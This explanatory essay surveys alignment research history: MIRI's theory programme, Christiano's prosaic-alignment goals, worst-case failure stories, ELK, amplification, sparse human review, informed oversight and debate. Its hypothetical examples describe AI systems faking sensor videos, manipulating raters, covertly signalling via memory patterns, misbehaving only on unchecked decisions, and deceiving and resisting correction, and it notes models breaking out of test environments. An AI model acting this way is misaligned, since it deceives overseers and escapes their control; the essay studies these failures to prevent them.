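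Dewey knew of no case in which a complete axiomatic description of reasoning had helped anyone predict, explain or fix the behaviour of a real AI system. Such descriptions already existed, including AIXI, an idealised agent that combines Solomonoff induction with planning. If this kind of theory were going to be useful for advanced AI, some of it should have been useful for the systems of 2017. A real system might also have to approximate the theory so crudely that it lost the theory's desirable properties.

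AI researchers had also shown little enthusiasm for MIRI's research. Open Philanthropy had asked eight outside academics and its own technical advisers to review five of MIRI's papers, and most of the reviewers thought the papers had little potential to reduce risk. Dewey rated MIRI's work in decision theory highly, and thought few philosophers had taken it up because MIRI was bad at explaining it to academics. Poor explanation accounted less well for the response to the AI papers, because the reviewers had mostly understood them. Dewey preferred to train systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, and expected that an approximate grasp of human judgement would be enough. Dewey still wanted enough of MIRI's research to continue for people to find out if this assessment was wrong.

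Soares replied that he meant early choices that look minor but later cause serious problems, and that he was not expecting tiny bugs to end the world. For example, in the 1970s the designers of the programming language C decided to mark the end of text with a special character instead of storing its length at the start. Programs that mishandle the marker run on into memory they should not touch, and decades later this was still a major source of security holes. Soares thought that a careful team without the right theory would most likely know it had failed, either because it could not build the AI or because it could see that its AI was misaligned but did not know how to fix it. He cited Shannon, Turing and Bayes as examples of how theory can be useful.

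His examples are good, but they show that some theories of information and reasoning have been useful. Dewey had not denied that, and was asking for a sign that this particular theory would be useful too.

People defended MIRI's work for different reasons, which made it hard to criticise. Rice and Manheim sorted the defences into four kinds.

| Defence | What the research has to deliver | Main reply |
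|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some insights that are useful for safety | The work might speed up AI capabilities too |
| Deconfusion | Clearer ideas about agents and reasoning, with or without an exact theory | Vague ideas are too remote from real systems, and other research also clears up confusion |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build one capable system that people understand | No such theory exists, or it would cost too much to apply |
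| Prediction | A theory exact enough to predict roughly what any AI system will do, however opaque | The same, for a more demanding goal |

MIRI's researchers mostly argued for deconfusion. They compared AI alignment without it to planning a Moon landing before anyone had invented calculus. At least one of them, Abram Demski, also expected people to eventually be able to build agents from the ground up. Rice and Manheim found nobody at MIRI who promised a theory that could predict arbitrary systems, though the independent researcher John Wentworth was working towards one.

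The five-step argument's remedy is to move planning into transparent parts, which requires knowing how to build them. Deconfusion alone would not achieve this. Clearer concepts might help people notice dangers in a trained network, but they would not move its reasoning into transparent parts. MIRI most often defended its research as deconfusion, which was therefore easier than defending it as a way to learn how to build those parts, as its main argument required.

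### How the programme ended

In 2017 MIRI moved much of its effort from this theoretical work to a new, mostly secret line of research that was closer to engineering. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) explains that Soares had hoped to find practical foundations for building alignable AI without gradient descent. By December 2020 he judged that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to make it their main work. He could not tell whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. Part of the trouble was that they expected powerful AI to arrive before they could finish.

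Not all of MIRI's research failed. MIRI continued smaller-scale work on the theory of agents, which in 2020 included infra-Bayesianism, Vanessa Kosoy's framework for reasoning when the truth may not be among the hypotheses being considered. But the project that came closest to the remedy in Taylor's argument did not produce a remedy. MIRI published little of that project's research, so outsiders cannot say much about which of Soares's explanations is right.

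His 2023 essay, *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, is more pessimistic. He says AI researchers once tried to develop a theory of cognition, failed, and turned to training enormous networks that they do not understand. He still thinks alignment needs a science of minds, but he no longer expects that science to be developed safely. He argues that anyone who works out how a network operates will probably learn how to make it more capable before learning how to aim it. He also argues that regulators will not be able to tell a real solution from a false one while the field has so little theory to judge by. Even a good theory, in his view, would have to work the first time an AI had a real chance to seize power. He compares earlier tests to letting someone play at being dictator of a town for a while, which reveals little about how they would behave with an army.

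The obstacle about capability also applies to MIRI's old programme. If understanding reasoning makes AI stronger sooner than it makes AI safer, a successful theory of reasoning might have brought the danger closer. One reader also found it odd to call AI less scientific now that there are working systems to study. The reader pointed out that the Wright brothers found much of the published aerodynamics was wrong, replaced it with their own measurements, and solved steering once they had a glider good enough to practise on. The comparison is encouraging for people who study trained networks, but it does less to answer Soares's last point, because a glider crash does not prevent the next attempt.

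By early 2024, MIRI had put policy and public communication ahead of research. Soares and Yudkowsky both thought that humanity should find ways to make people smarter before attempting technical alignment. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a wide audience the idea behind Taylor's second step, which is that modern AI is grown, not crafted, so its makers know the process that produced it but don't understand the resulting system. Exame's interview with Soares, *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (2026), presents the book as the point at which he gave up on the technical route.

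MIRI's budget has changed much less than its work. It spent a little over $7.4 million in 2020 and expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, is a draft treaty written for MIRI's governance team that would halt dangerous advances while keeping today's safe applications available. In May 2026, MIRI restated its view that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, the most likely outcome is catastrophe. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity* (2026), Soares wants governments to stop the training of general-purpose systems and favour specialised ones, for uses such as cancer research and safer self-driving cars. This returns to Cotton-Barratt's first doubt, because if powerful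 AI need not be a good planner in general, governments can try to keep it from being one.

### Whether deep learning refuted the argument

Yudkowsky wrongly expected some approach other than deep learning to reach milestones such as mastering Go, and MIRI's search for a more alignable alternative failed. Neither failure refutes the five-step argument, because Soares never claimed that capable AI would need a theory of reasoning, and the rise of capable systems that nobody understands matches the argument's prediction.

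The success of deep learning has made the remedy less realistic, though. In 2017 one could hope that AI built from understood parts would arrive first, or soon after. Anyone who accepts the argument today has to either stop AI development or find a way to align systems whose reasoning nobody designed. This makes the conclusion more urgent, but only for people who already believe that opaque planners acquire bad goals, because the networks' success is very little evidence about their goals.

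Experience with current systems has not settled this either. Soares told Exame that today's AIs are safe because they would fail if they tried to destroy humanity. If so, years without a disaster are no evidence against him. His position is consistent but hard to test until testing becomes dangerous. He also sees early signs of trouble in recent incidents in which models broke out of test environments and attacked real systems. Those incidents show that training can produce behaviour nobody asked for. They are weaker evidence for alien goals, because a model that breaks rules to complete its task may still have a goal close to the one it was given.

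Ngo thinks MIRI and Christiano both overlooked the possibility that people might build a network without understanding intelligence, then use an understanding of intelligence to align it. Both treated a theory of intelligence as something for building aligned AI from scratch, so the theory seemed to lose its purpose when trained networks won. Using the theory only for alignment would avoid the competition that principled AI lost, but the theory would have to apply to systems its creators did not design. That is closer to the prediction that nobody at MIRI had promised than to the single transparent design that MIRI was looking for. One early contributor to the field, commenting on *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment*, sees little connection between the theory of agents and the AI that companies are building now, and values the work as mathematics and philosophy.

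## Christiano's case for aligning whatever training produces

In November 2016, Christiano published an essay arguing that alignment research should focus on prosaic AI, meaning AI that can be built without new insight into how intelligence works.

Christiano expected developers to train such a system by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. This works when someone can calculate the score. He imagined an automated company whose score is its profit. It might sell cheaper goods than any human firm, but also influence government policy and extort people. While it was weak, the law could restrain it, and its shareholders would benefit as long as they controlled its computers and its reward. But nobody knew how to make it act for the shareholders once it was far more capable than they were, because what they wanted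 was harder to measure than profit.

Developers could agree to restrict powerful systems or stop them from acting on their own, but a few who broke the agreement might overtake everyone else. Christiano thought the world would probably cope, though with a significant risk of disaster.

### Starting before the AI exists

Christiano argued that if powerful AI was going to be prosaic, researchers already knew roughly what it would look like. He was answering people who thought that useful work on alignment had to wait for that knowledge. In 2016, researchers could write a learning program that might become superhuman with enough computing power and adjustment, but they could not write a comparable program for alignment. Building the AI would settle details such as the layout of the network, which hardly mattered to existing alignment proposals, but it would not supply the missing ideas.

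He also put a limit on how much researchers could gain by waiting. Suppose there are four equally likely designs for advanced AI, and each needs a completely different alignment method. Someone who picks one design and works on it now has a one in four chance of doing useful work, so an hour's work after the design is known is worth, on average, at most four times as much as an hour's work now. In general, waiting multiplies the value of an hour's work by at most 1/p, where p is the probability of the likeliest design. Christiano agreed, when a reader questioned the formula, that an unlucky researcher could still waste years on the wrong design. But he guessed that an hour of alignment work was perhaps ten times as important if AI arrived within 15 years as if it came later, and AI was also most likely to be prosaic if it arrived early.

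If alignment turns out to be very easy, researchers should be able to solve it quickly and move on. If AI turns out not to be prosaic, it will probably still use many of the same techniques, so the work would carry over.

Christiano replied to MIRI that anyone who confidently claims that nobody can align prosaic AI has to rule out every method anyone might ever invent. This is like claiming that nobody can break into a certain computer system, which people often get wrong because they have not thought of every attack. He concluded only that the arguments against alignment were much too informal to justify confidence, not that alignment was possible.

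Christiano's argument is a good reply to a claim of impossibility, but MIRI could be pessimistic without making that claim. If a method exists but nobody finds it before developers build dangerous systems, the result is the same as if no method existed. His argument gives little reason to expect that anyone will find one in time.

### How the forecast has held up

In 2016 Christiano put the chance that people would build prosaic AI at more than 10%. He meant this as a minimum, which was enough for his argument because even a 10% chance of something so dangerous would justify a lot of research. As an estimate, it looks far too low in 2026, since the leading systems came about much as he described. He was still cautious about timing in 2021, when he told Filan in an interview that there was a 5% or 10% chance that within ten years AI would be able to do most of what people do, much faster.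 Half of that decade has passed, and those odds look low too.

Christiano was less accurate about how developers would train the systems. He expected them to rely mostly on reinforcement learning, but today's models are first trained to predict text, so they learn a great deal about what people want before they are rewarded for acting on that information. This detail probably matters more to alignment than he expected such details to, although a system can have information about what people want without pursuing it as a goal.

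### A recipe for each research programme

Alignment researchers are a small minority of AI researchers, so they are unlikely to invent better AI than everyone else. Christiano wanted them to use whatever the rest of the field invents. Whatever makes an unaligned system capable should be able to make an aligned system capable too. For example, if a network is capable because gradient descent improved its score for competence, researchers would look for a way to run gradient descent on a score for competence and alignment together. Nobody knows how to calculate the alignment part of that score.

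Christiano stated the goal most precisely in the comments on Taylor's post. He wanted a recipe that takes the intermediate products of a research programme, such as better network designs, better training algorithms and ever larger computers, and produces an aligned system about as capable and cheap as the one the programme would have produced. He had first hoped that the extra work of alignment would be a fixed amount regardless of the programme's size, but he decided this was too much to ask. His revised goal was for the extra work to grow more slowly than the programme.

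The difference is large for big programmes. The table compares an overhead of 10% with one equal to the square root of the hours spent on the programme.

| Hours spent on the programme | Extra hours at 10% | Extra hours at the square root | Square root as a share of the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100 million | 10 million | 10,000 | 0.01% |

With the square-root overhead, the share of effort that goes into alignment falls towards zero as AI development grows, so developers have less and less reason to skip it. Christiano wanted alignment's share of the cost of running the system to fall towards zero too.

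Overhead that grows slowly can still be large at the start. If the overhead were 1,000 times the square root of a programme's hours, a programme of 1 million hours would need another 1 million for alignment, an overhead of 100%. At 100 million hours, the overhead would fall to 10%. A recipe like this would meet Christiano's goal but still require too many extra hours for the first developers who needed it.

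He had a practical reason for setting such a strict standard. An alignment method that forbids developers to use some technique is not fully competitive, and nobody can tell how far behind it will leave them until they know how useful the technique is. Researchers who accept what looks like a moderate disadvantage may therefore be accepting a huge one.

### Find a solution or a reason there is none

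Christiano's working rule was to keep looking for a method that meets the whole goal until somebody finds a fundamental obstruction, a clear reason why no method of that kind can work. Researchers then know which part of the goal they have to give up.

The rule comes from his experience of theoretical computer science. He told AI Impacts that many algorithm problems made up at random are impossible to solve. Of the rest, people can solve a lot within a year and many others within ten or a hundred years. Few problems with a clean statement are possible to solve but extremely hard. He mentioned one exception, factoring large numbers, where researchers have made a series of small improvements over a very long time.

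Taylor gave an example from statistics of a fundamental obstruction. A program that learns to predict y from x can be guaranteed to be accurate on the kinds of x it was trained on. Suppose that in training x was always between 0 and 1, and y was always equal to x. One program may have learned "y equals x", and another "y equals x up to 1, and minus x after that". Their predictions are identical on all the training data, but at x = 5 the first predicts 5 and the second −5. A better statistical method could not determine which is right, because the data does not contain that information. Researchers have to obtain more information or make an assumption about the rule.

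For some problems, researchers have found neither a fast method nor a proof that none exists. A large family of these, called NP-complete, includes many kinds of timetabling. Proposed answers to these problems are easy to check, but nobody knows a fast way to find one. Taylor pointed out that this family is still useful as a boundary. Researchers who find that their problem belongs to it know that a fast, fully general method would be a historic discovery, so they usually look for something less ambitious.

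Either result would be valuable for alignment, because developers could use a solution and an obstruction might persuade them that they had to coordinate. Christiano told AI Impacts that there is a big difference between telling people that trial and error may fail and showing them why it will. He said he would be nearly as pessimistic as MIRI if he believed both that aligning prosaic AI was hopelessly hard and that nobody would ever have better evidence for this than MIRI already had.

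One commentator on Christiano's plans feared that researchers might spend years trying to make systems provably robust without succeeding or learning why they had failed, while the systems that developers actually trained turned out to be robust enough. Most of that work would then have been useless. The objection is serious because alignment has no exact definition, and theorists usually prove something impossible only after defining it.

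Christiano's goal also contains a hidden "for all", as Taylor noted. The goal and its denial are:

- For every research programme, there is a recipe that works.
- There is a research programme for which no recipe works.

To prove his claim, Christiano would have to show that it holds for every programme, while a sceptic would have to rule out every recipe to refute it. Taylor did not see this as a reason to give up the approach, since if it failed, researchers would probably run into an obstruction and learn what to aim for instead. Covering every programme is also less daunting in 2026 than it was in 2017, because the leading developers all train large networks by gradient descent. A recipe for that family of methods would cover most of the systems people are worried about.

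### Trying to defeat every proposal

Christiano later turned this rule into a research method, described in *My research methodology* (2021). He called an AI egregiously misaligned if it strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. Most ways of preventing this depend on what networks tend to learn, which may change as they become more capable. Christiano wanted a training method that would work whatever networks learned. He would propose one, then try to tell a plausible story in which it produced an egregiously misaligned system or an uncompetitive one. If he found such a story, he rejected the proposal, even if he thought it unlikely to come true.

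His first example starts with a network that predicts what a set of cameras will show after any series of actions. People rate the predicted videos, another network learns to imitate their ratings, and the AI carries out the plan with the best predicted rating. In Christiano's story, the first network understands the world better than the people do. Some plans would take control of the cameras through steps whose significance the raters would miss, such as a change to a configuration file or an innocent-looking email that brings in an outside attacker. A faked video can look better than any real future, so the AI chooses a plan that fakes the video.

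Developers could give the raters AI assistants to point out what they had missed, as Christiano proposes in amplification. In his second story, the network's picture of the world came from an enormous search over possible models of physics. Nobody can divide that search into pieces for the assistants, so the assistants cannot find out what information the network has about events off camera, such as what code a computer is running. Developers who rely on that information anyway may get the faked video again, but without it they fall behind competitors who use it.

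Christiano's next idea, which he called imitative generalisation, was to search only for models of the world that people can understand, and to choose one that they find plausible and that lets them predict the videos. This could fail if the AI finds a model that describes the world only as atoms, and predicts each video by reading it from the simulated computer that stores it. Explaining how atoms make up people and houses would make the model longer without improving its predictions, so the search would leave that out. People would then have an accurate model but be unable to find anything they care about in it.

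This last story contradicts itself, because a computer cannot simulate in detail a world that includes the computer itself. Christiano repaired it by supposing that the model uses concepts that are alien to people, simpler than human concepts, and less detailed than atoms. The repaired story seemed possible to him, so he went back to looking for a better method.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* applies the same method to other people's proposals. The Center, where Christiano worked, wanted a way to train a "reporter", a component that answers questions using a network's knowledge. But the reporter might instead learn to simulate a person and say whatever that person would believe. Some proposals assumed that parts of such a simulator would also be useful for other tasks that involve predicting people, so training could penalise the simulator. The Center replied that a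 network might learn a scrambled simulator whose parts nobody could reuse. If simulating a person is much simpler than reporting honestly, even the scrambled simulator could be simpler than an honest reporter. The Center did not have to show that real networks do this, because one possible case is enough to defeat a proposal meant to work in every case.

Real networks are unlikely to learn anything as tidy as a simulation of atoms. Christiano replied that powerful networks will probably take steps that resemble logical deduction or physical modelling. He doubted that a method which failed in the simple case would succeed in a complicated one, and he had not seen any alignment method that depended on a network being messy. He thought a bigger and messier network was more likely to contain some part that people can understand, but less likely to consist entirely of such parts.

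Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, asked how Christiano decided that a story was good enough. One could say of any training method that its designers failed to foresee some situation, that the network learned a habit which fails in that situation, and that the situation then arises. Christiano said that he might start from a story like that but would keep adding details, such as what the network had learned and why this led it to do harm. He dropped the story if the details contradicted one another, and accepted it if he found no contradiction after a reasonable effort. He admitted that this takes judgement. Shah did not object to the method but did not feel able to apply it without Christiano's intuitions. This is a drawback because the whole field is supposed to be able to use the method to decide when to give up on an idea.

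Yudkowsky objected to Christiano's first version of the essay, which called egregious misalignment an extreme and somewhat strange failure. He thought it was the normal result of optimising hard for almost anything, and that nobody could yet write a program that avoided it. Christiano compared the failure to opening a compressed file and finding that the file has made the computer record every keystroke and send the record to a stranger. He argued that this may happen by default if programmers are careless, but that good programmers should be able to prevent it, whatever the facts about compression. Another reader remarked that most possible bridges would fall down, but the ones engineers build rarely do. Yudkowsky answered that somebody has to know how to design a bridge that stays up, and that nobody has the equivalent knowledge for AI.

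Yudkowsky is right that "strange" was a misleading word for something nobody knows how to avoid, and Christiano changed the wording. They agreed that the problem was unsolved but disagreed about how likely anyone was to solve it. Christiano put the chance of finding a method for which he could not tell a plausible story of failure at 25–50%. He expected the case for such a method's safety to rest on good arguments and some years of failed attempts to defeat it, not on a proof. He also thought there might be a 50% chance that no big theoretical insight was coming and that only experiments would matter.

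Christiano's optimism did not depend mainly on this research. He guessed that his greater hopes for new alignment methods accounted for perhaps a quarter to a half of the total risk. He disagreed with Yudkowsky more because he thought improvised methods would probably work until early AI systems had completely changed the situation.

### Wei Dai's objections

In the discussion below Taylor's post, the computer engineer Wei Dai gave the most detailed criticism of Christiano's goal. He was more pessimistic than either side about building aligned AI that could compete.

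Dai doubted that anyone could judge research programmes one at a time. Even if programmes A and B each had an alignment recipe, developers who combined them could get a powerful unaligned system for which neither recipe worked. There might also be a recipe for the combination but none for either part. Dai concluded that a meaningful goal would have to treat the whole world's AI research as a single programme. Christiano planned to work on A, then B, then both together, starting with the combinations that developers seemed most likely to use. He expected that people who could handle A and B separately could often handle them together, but he accepted that some combinations would create new problems, and he thought the plan had little chance without new concepts. This answer makes the goal more practical but weaker, because researchers would have to keep revising their recipes as the field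 changed.

Dai also thought that aligned AI would lose out for many mundane reasons, not a fundamental one. A system whose only goal is to make paperclips can carry that simple goal into each new version of itself. An aligned system has to preserve a complicated and partly unknown set of human values through every revision, and if it answers to a human controller, attackers can target that person. Aligned AI would cost more to design, program, maintain and protect. Dai did not expect anyone to prove that people cannot build an efficient aligned AI, because one almost certainly exists among all possible programs. But its builders might need much more time and money than their competitors.

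Christiano replied that he was hoping for a small overhead, not for none. He thought anything from 0.1% to 1,000% extra was plausible, and guessed that the overhead would grow more slowly than the systems did. Taylor suggested that many small failures could amount to an obstruction. Researchers might find that each aligned version of an algorithm lacked some source of the original's power, add it, and then find another missing. If they understood why this would never end, they would have learned nearly as much as from a proof.

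Taylor's suggestion works if the failures have a common cause, but the burdens of maintenance and security may not have one. Christiano's later remarks to AI Impacts partly support Dai. He said that the more messily a problem is stated, the less likely it is to be impossible and the more likely it is to take a lot of work. By his account, MIRI's pessimism rested partly on a similar concern, that a large, chaotic organisation in a hurry may not do something properly if that is even a little harder than doing it at all.

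Dai still questioned whether a solution and an obstruction were the only possible outcomes. Someone might prove that one design cannot be aligned, and other developers would assume that another competitive design could be. Christiano said it would be enough to convince people that one programme was dangerous, because they could then switch to another or agree to other precautions. Switching would be much harder now than in 2017, when companies had invested far less in large trained networks. But a proof about those networks would also be harder to ignore, since they are the systems developers are building.

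### The translation example

The example that worried Christiano most was an AI that learns to predict how people would rate a translation, then searches for the translation with the highest predicted rating. This could produce excellent translations, but as with the faked videos, a powerful enough search might find text that gets a high rating for some other reason, such as its effect on the person rating it. In the discussion with Dai, Christiano wrote that this example could well be an insurmountable obstruction, which would make his most ambitious goal impossible.

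Christiano's later essay *Universality and security amplification* explains why the problem remains even if, for safety, people translate in small steps that others can check. Its example, credited to Dai, is a translator who has learned from thousands of English sentences paired with their French versions but may be unable to say how they get from one to the other. The only way to use this knowledge is to show the translator a whole sentence.

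Christiano proposed dividing such tasks anyway and accepting worse results. The translation would suffer because no translator would see the full sentence, and after enough rounds of division the system might know no French and could only suggest consulting a dictionary. He hoped that it could still learn French from books and people, as long as it kept a general ability to reason. Dai answered that people's knowledge of how to be helpful may be as hard to put into words as their knowledge of French. A system that had lost part of that knowledge might take every request too literally, and would then be a poor judge of what to learn from others.

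Christiano remembered first discussing the example at a workshop in about 2016. Until mid-2017 he thought his existing approach might handle it without too many big changes, but by early 2018 he had decided it needed fundamentally new ingredients. The main difficulty was that what a system works out while learning from a huge set of examples may be too large to memorise and too complicated to work out again whenever someone asks a question. His second story, about knowledge that assistants cannot reach, is a more general version of this difficulty. He devised imitative generalisation to deal with the difficulty, and then found the story about alien concepts. In 2021, after about five years, he had no method that could handle the worst case and no clean argument that his original approach had to fail.

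## Splitting the task instead of the system

Christiano's original approach was to split an AI system's work, rather than its network, into pieces small enough for a person to judge. No official can tell whether an AI-drafted national budget is sound just by reading it, but one official can check a tax forecast and another a pension estimate. If enough small checks add up to a check on the whole, people could supervise a system without understanding how it works.

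### Amplification, step by step

Christiano's October 2016 essay *capability amplification* describes how to get better answers from a system than it gives alone. His example is a system that cannot say whether salt or sugar dissolves better in water. A person asks it how scientists measure solubility, then how much of each dissolves in a litre. It answers 360 grams for salt and 2 kilograms for sugar, and the person concludes that sugar is about six times as soluble.

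Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned this into a training procedure:

1. A person breaks a question into sub-questions, sends each one to a copy of the current model, and combines the replies into an answer.
2. A second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines replies, because people work too slowly to produce all the training data.
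3. This imitator and copies of the current model answer a large number of new questions together.
4. Developers train the current model to give the combined answers directly, without splitting anything.
5. The person now has better assistants, and the cycle repeats.

*Problems with Amplification/Distillation* writes the cycle as A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n])), where H is the person, A[n] is the model after n rounds, and "Distil" is the training in step 4. The first model can be useless. The person then works alone, and the model learns only the easy answers. The person can then use those answers to handle slightly harder questions.

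Progress could be fast in theory. Suppose the person always asks ten sub-questions and the model learns perfectly. After one round, the model answers like one person. After two, it answers like a group of 11, one person with ten helpers, and after six, like an organisation of 111,111 people. Each new training answer still takes only one person and ten calls to the model.

Training then discards the organisation. Christiano and colleagues expected that the model would generally not follow the steps that produced its training data, and might learn to treat a problem as a whole. This makes the model fast, but also as disorganised as any other network. People can read the sub-questions used to produce its training answers, but not the reasoning the trained model uses.

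The 2018 paper tested the procedure on five kinds of puzzle, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. Another was finding where an item ends up after up to 64 repeats of the same shuffle. That puzzle is easy to split, because 64 shuffles are 32 shuffles followed by 32 more. The model learned all five almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers, but used about twice as much computation per question. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved questions.

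However, a short program did the splitting, not a person. Researchers use the term "factored cognition" for reasoning divided into small pieces that different workers can handle separately. Christiano and colleagues pointed out that their experiments gave no information about whether people could factor interesting real-world tasks, which was MIRI's main doubt.

### Checking one decision in a million

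Splitting up work takes time, and a system that had to wait for a committee before every decision would be too slow to compete. Christiano's answer, in *human in the counterfactual loop*, was to consult people very rarely. Whenever the system needs a judgement, it predicts what a person would say and acts on the prediction. A person reviews a random sample of the decisions, perhaps one in 100,000, possibly long after the system has made them.

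The average cost is the length of a review multiplied by its probability. If each review takes a full day, or 86,400 seconds, and the system requests one for every million decisions, then:

added time per decision = 86,400 / 1,000,000 ≈ 0.09 seconds

At Christiano's rate of one in 100,000, it is about 0.9 seconds. So people can review a decision very thoroughly, with many assistants, as long as they review few decisions.

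This depends on a guarantee about learning. If the system cannot predict the coin, the decisions that people review are a fair sample of all its decisions. A system that predicts people's judgements well on the sample must then predict them about as well on the rest, and it cannot behave badly only on the decisions that nobody will check. It also has to learn from few examples, because a billion decisions would produce only 1,000 reviews.

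The guarantee covers average behaviour, so it is weak protection against rare disasters. Suppose a system makes a catastrophic choice once in ten million decisions and people review one decision in a million. On average, the system would make a million catastrophic choices before anybody reviewed one. Christiano also acknowledged that a flexible system with the goal of excluding people would have many opportunities to do so. Sparse review reduces the human effort needed to oversee a system that is already trying to predict what people want, but it does not give a system that aim.

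*Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues that researchers should often expect to be able to judge a few cases themselves, with a great deal of time and help. If so, reviewing only a few cases would be very useful. It would be much less useful if people couldn't judge a case correctly even with unlimited time and help.

### Whether aligned parts make an aligned whole

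In May 2018, MIRI published Yudkowsky's objections to amplification, with Christiano's replies. Yudkowsky found the idea exciting and recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use, but could not see how all the parts of the plan could work at the same time.

Yudkowsky started from a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following written rules. Searle concluded that the whole arrangement does not understand Chinese because the person does not. Yudkowsky thought the whole could understand Chinese, but he noted that the person cannot use the messages to order the food they like without understanding them. Similarly, thousands of well-meaning people who each handle a fragment of a plan cannot steer it towards good ends if none of them knows what the plan is for. Yudkowsky called such an organisation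 a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy".

Christiano replied that he was not assuming that good parts always make a good whole. He thought a system becomes misaligned because something in it is optimising for the wrong thing, so he wanted to build weak agents that did no harmful optimisation, combine them in a way that added none, and repeat. This claim is more careful, but the approach requires a way to recognise harmful optimisation inside a large organisation of agents, and Christiano listed understanding this better among the problems he had yet to solve.

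Yudkowsky's test case was Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training networks that uses the curvature of the loss (how fast its slopes change). A network with a million weights has a trillion such curvatures, and the method avoids writing them all down. Yudkowsky chose it because no everyday comparison explains it well enough for an engineer to use it. He imagined agents who start out knowing only arithmetic and exist for one day, long enough to learn algebra. He asked how any number of them could invent this method, unless they were blindly running a larger program that understood calculus when they did not.

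Christiano thought that amplification could do things that looked even harder to him, and suggested running experiments. But he had raised nearly the same difficulty in 2016, when he asked how people who each work for one day, and have never encountered calculus, could write a good textbook on general relativity. The understanding would have to be spread over many people, who would still have to write individual sentences that explained the theory correctly. He said then that this sounded like a hard problem.

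Language models have since made the example easier without resolving the objection. A current model can already do calculus, so nobody has to assemble that ability out of agents who lack it. But the model acquired it through gradient descent on a huge amount of text, in a form nobody designed. Developers have obtained capable parts for an amplified system by giving up the original starting point, an agent too weak to be dangerous.

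Yudkowsky also questioned what would keep such a system on course as it improved. AlphaGo could learn from its own search because the rules of Go determine who won. An amplified system has no such outside standard, only the opinions of the people in it. Christiano accepted that amplification could not do better than letting a person think for as long as they liked, but he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually.

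The organisation might also become capable by searching for whatever its members would approve of. Yudkowsky expected a powerful search of this kind to manipulate them. Christiano agreed that this would mean going "back to square one", and that amplification worked only if it could add capability without such a search. He thought he and Yudkowsky disagreed about "the decomposability of cognitive work". Unless hard thinking divides into steps that people can follow, developers have to use the search or accept a weaker system.

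### Imperfect copies

Step 4 of the cycle creates another problem because it requires a network to imitate people, or groups of people and models. Yudkowsky accepted that an exact imitation of a good person would be as safe as that person, but he thought exact imitation was harder than outperforming a person. For example, people are much smarter than a pocket calculator, but they cannot imitate one without pencil and paper. A network that could imitate a person exactly might therefore have to be more capable than the person, and developers would need to trust it before they had a way to align it.

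At one time Christiano had suggested training perhaps a million different predictors, in the hope that at least one would be honest, and testing them against real people wherever they disagreed. Yudkowsky worked out how hard it would be to catch a dishonest one. Suppose it gives a harmful message a one-in-a-million chance of replacing a normal one. It then has to lower the probability of everything else by only a millionth, so each observation of a real person barely counts against it:

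relative odds after 1 million observations = 0.999999^1,000,000 ≈ 0.37

Reducing the odds to one in a thousand would take about 7 million observations. If each is a day of someone's thinking, that is about 19,000 years of work. Christiano guessed that better mathematics could reduce the number to a few observations per bad predictor. But he had become pessimistic about using a huge set of predictors anyway, and agreed that a system a million times slower would be useless. He thought even a tenfold slowdown was almost hopeless.

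Christiano's plan did not require perfect copies, but he wanted any flaws to make a copy less competent without giving it different goals. Yudkowsky had conceded that a copy exactly like Christiano but five IQ points lower would be fairly safe. A copy that people merely could not tell from a human would be far more dangerous, because it could have any bad property they cannot detect.

### X and only X

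Yudkowsky illustrated an undetectable property with a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. Developers can easily train an AI to write programs that do this well, because they can run each program, check whether it works and count its moves. But the program might also switch the computer's memory on and off in a pattern that sends mobile-phone signals. The test would not detect this, because it measures only how well the program solves the cube.

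Yudkowsky called this the "X-and-only-X" problem. Developers can reward X, the property they can check, but they want a program optimised for X and nothing else. Yudkowsky did not think the problem was unsolvable, but he thought it belonged to a class of difficulties that together could plausibly add two years to the development of a safe system, while a less careful competitor trained only for X.

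In Christiano's slightly different version of the difficulty, training selects a system only for X, but that system may be pursuing Y, and then its actions serve both. He proposed "informed oversight", in which a more capable overseer has access to the system's reasoning behind each action it examines. The overseer would be an amplified version of an earlier, trusted model. It might share weights with the system it oversees, so that one part acts and another explains the action. With this access, the overseer should be able to detect a program's second purpose even if the program's output looks perfect.

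Christiano would also need to find situations in which the system might behave badly, or prove that none exist, because an overseer can examine only the actions it sees. He told Yudkowsky that if either part turned out to be impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

Informed oversight is a sensible answer to the phone-signal example, but it makes splitting tasks somewhat less appealing, because someone must be able to get information out of the network. As in Christiano's story about the search over models of physics, even an overseer with many assistants might not be able to get that information.

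### Debate and the arguments nobody can check

Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a related method, debate, in 2018. Two AI systems defend opposing answers to a question, and a person or a weaker AI decides which is right. Unlike the independent copies of a model that answer sub-questions in amplification, an opponent in a debate has a reason to look for the weakest part of an argument.

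*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an AI that has written a large piece of software. Its opponent claims that one function gives a wrong result. The first AI traces the function step by step, the opponent disputes a single step that uses a software library, and they end up disagreeing about which version of the library is installed. A person can check that quickly without understanding the rest of the code. Larger tasks save the person more checking, because ten halvings narrow a dispute about a 1,024-step calculation to one step.

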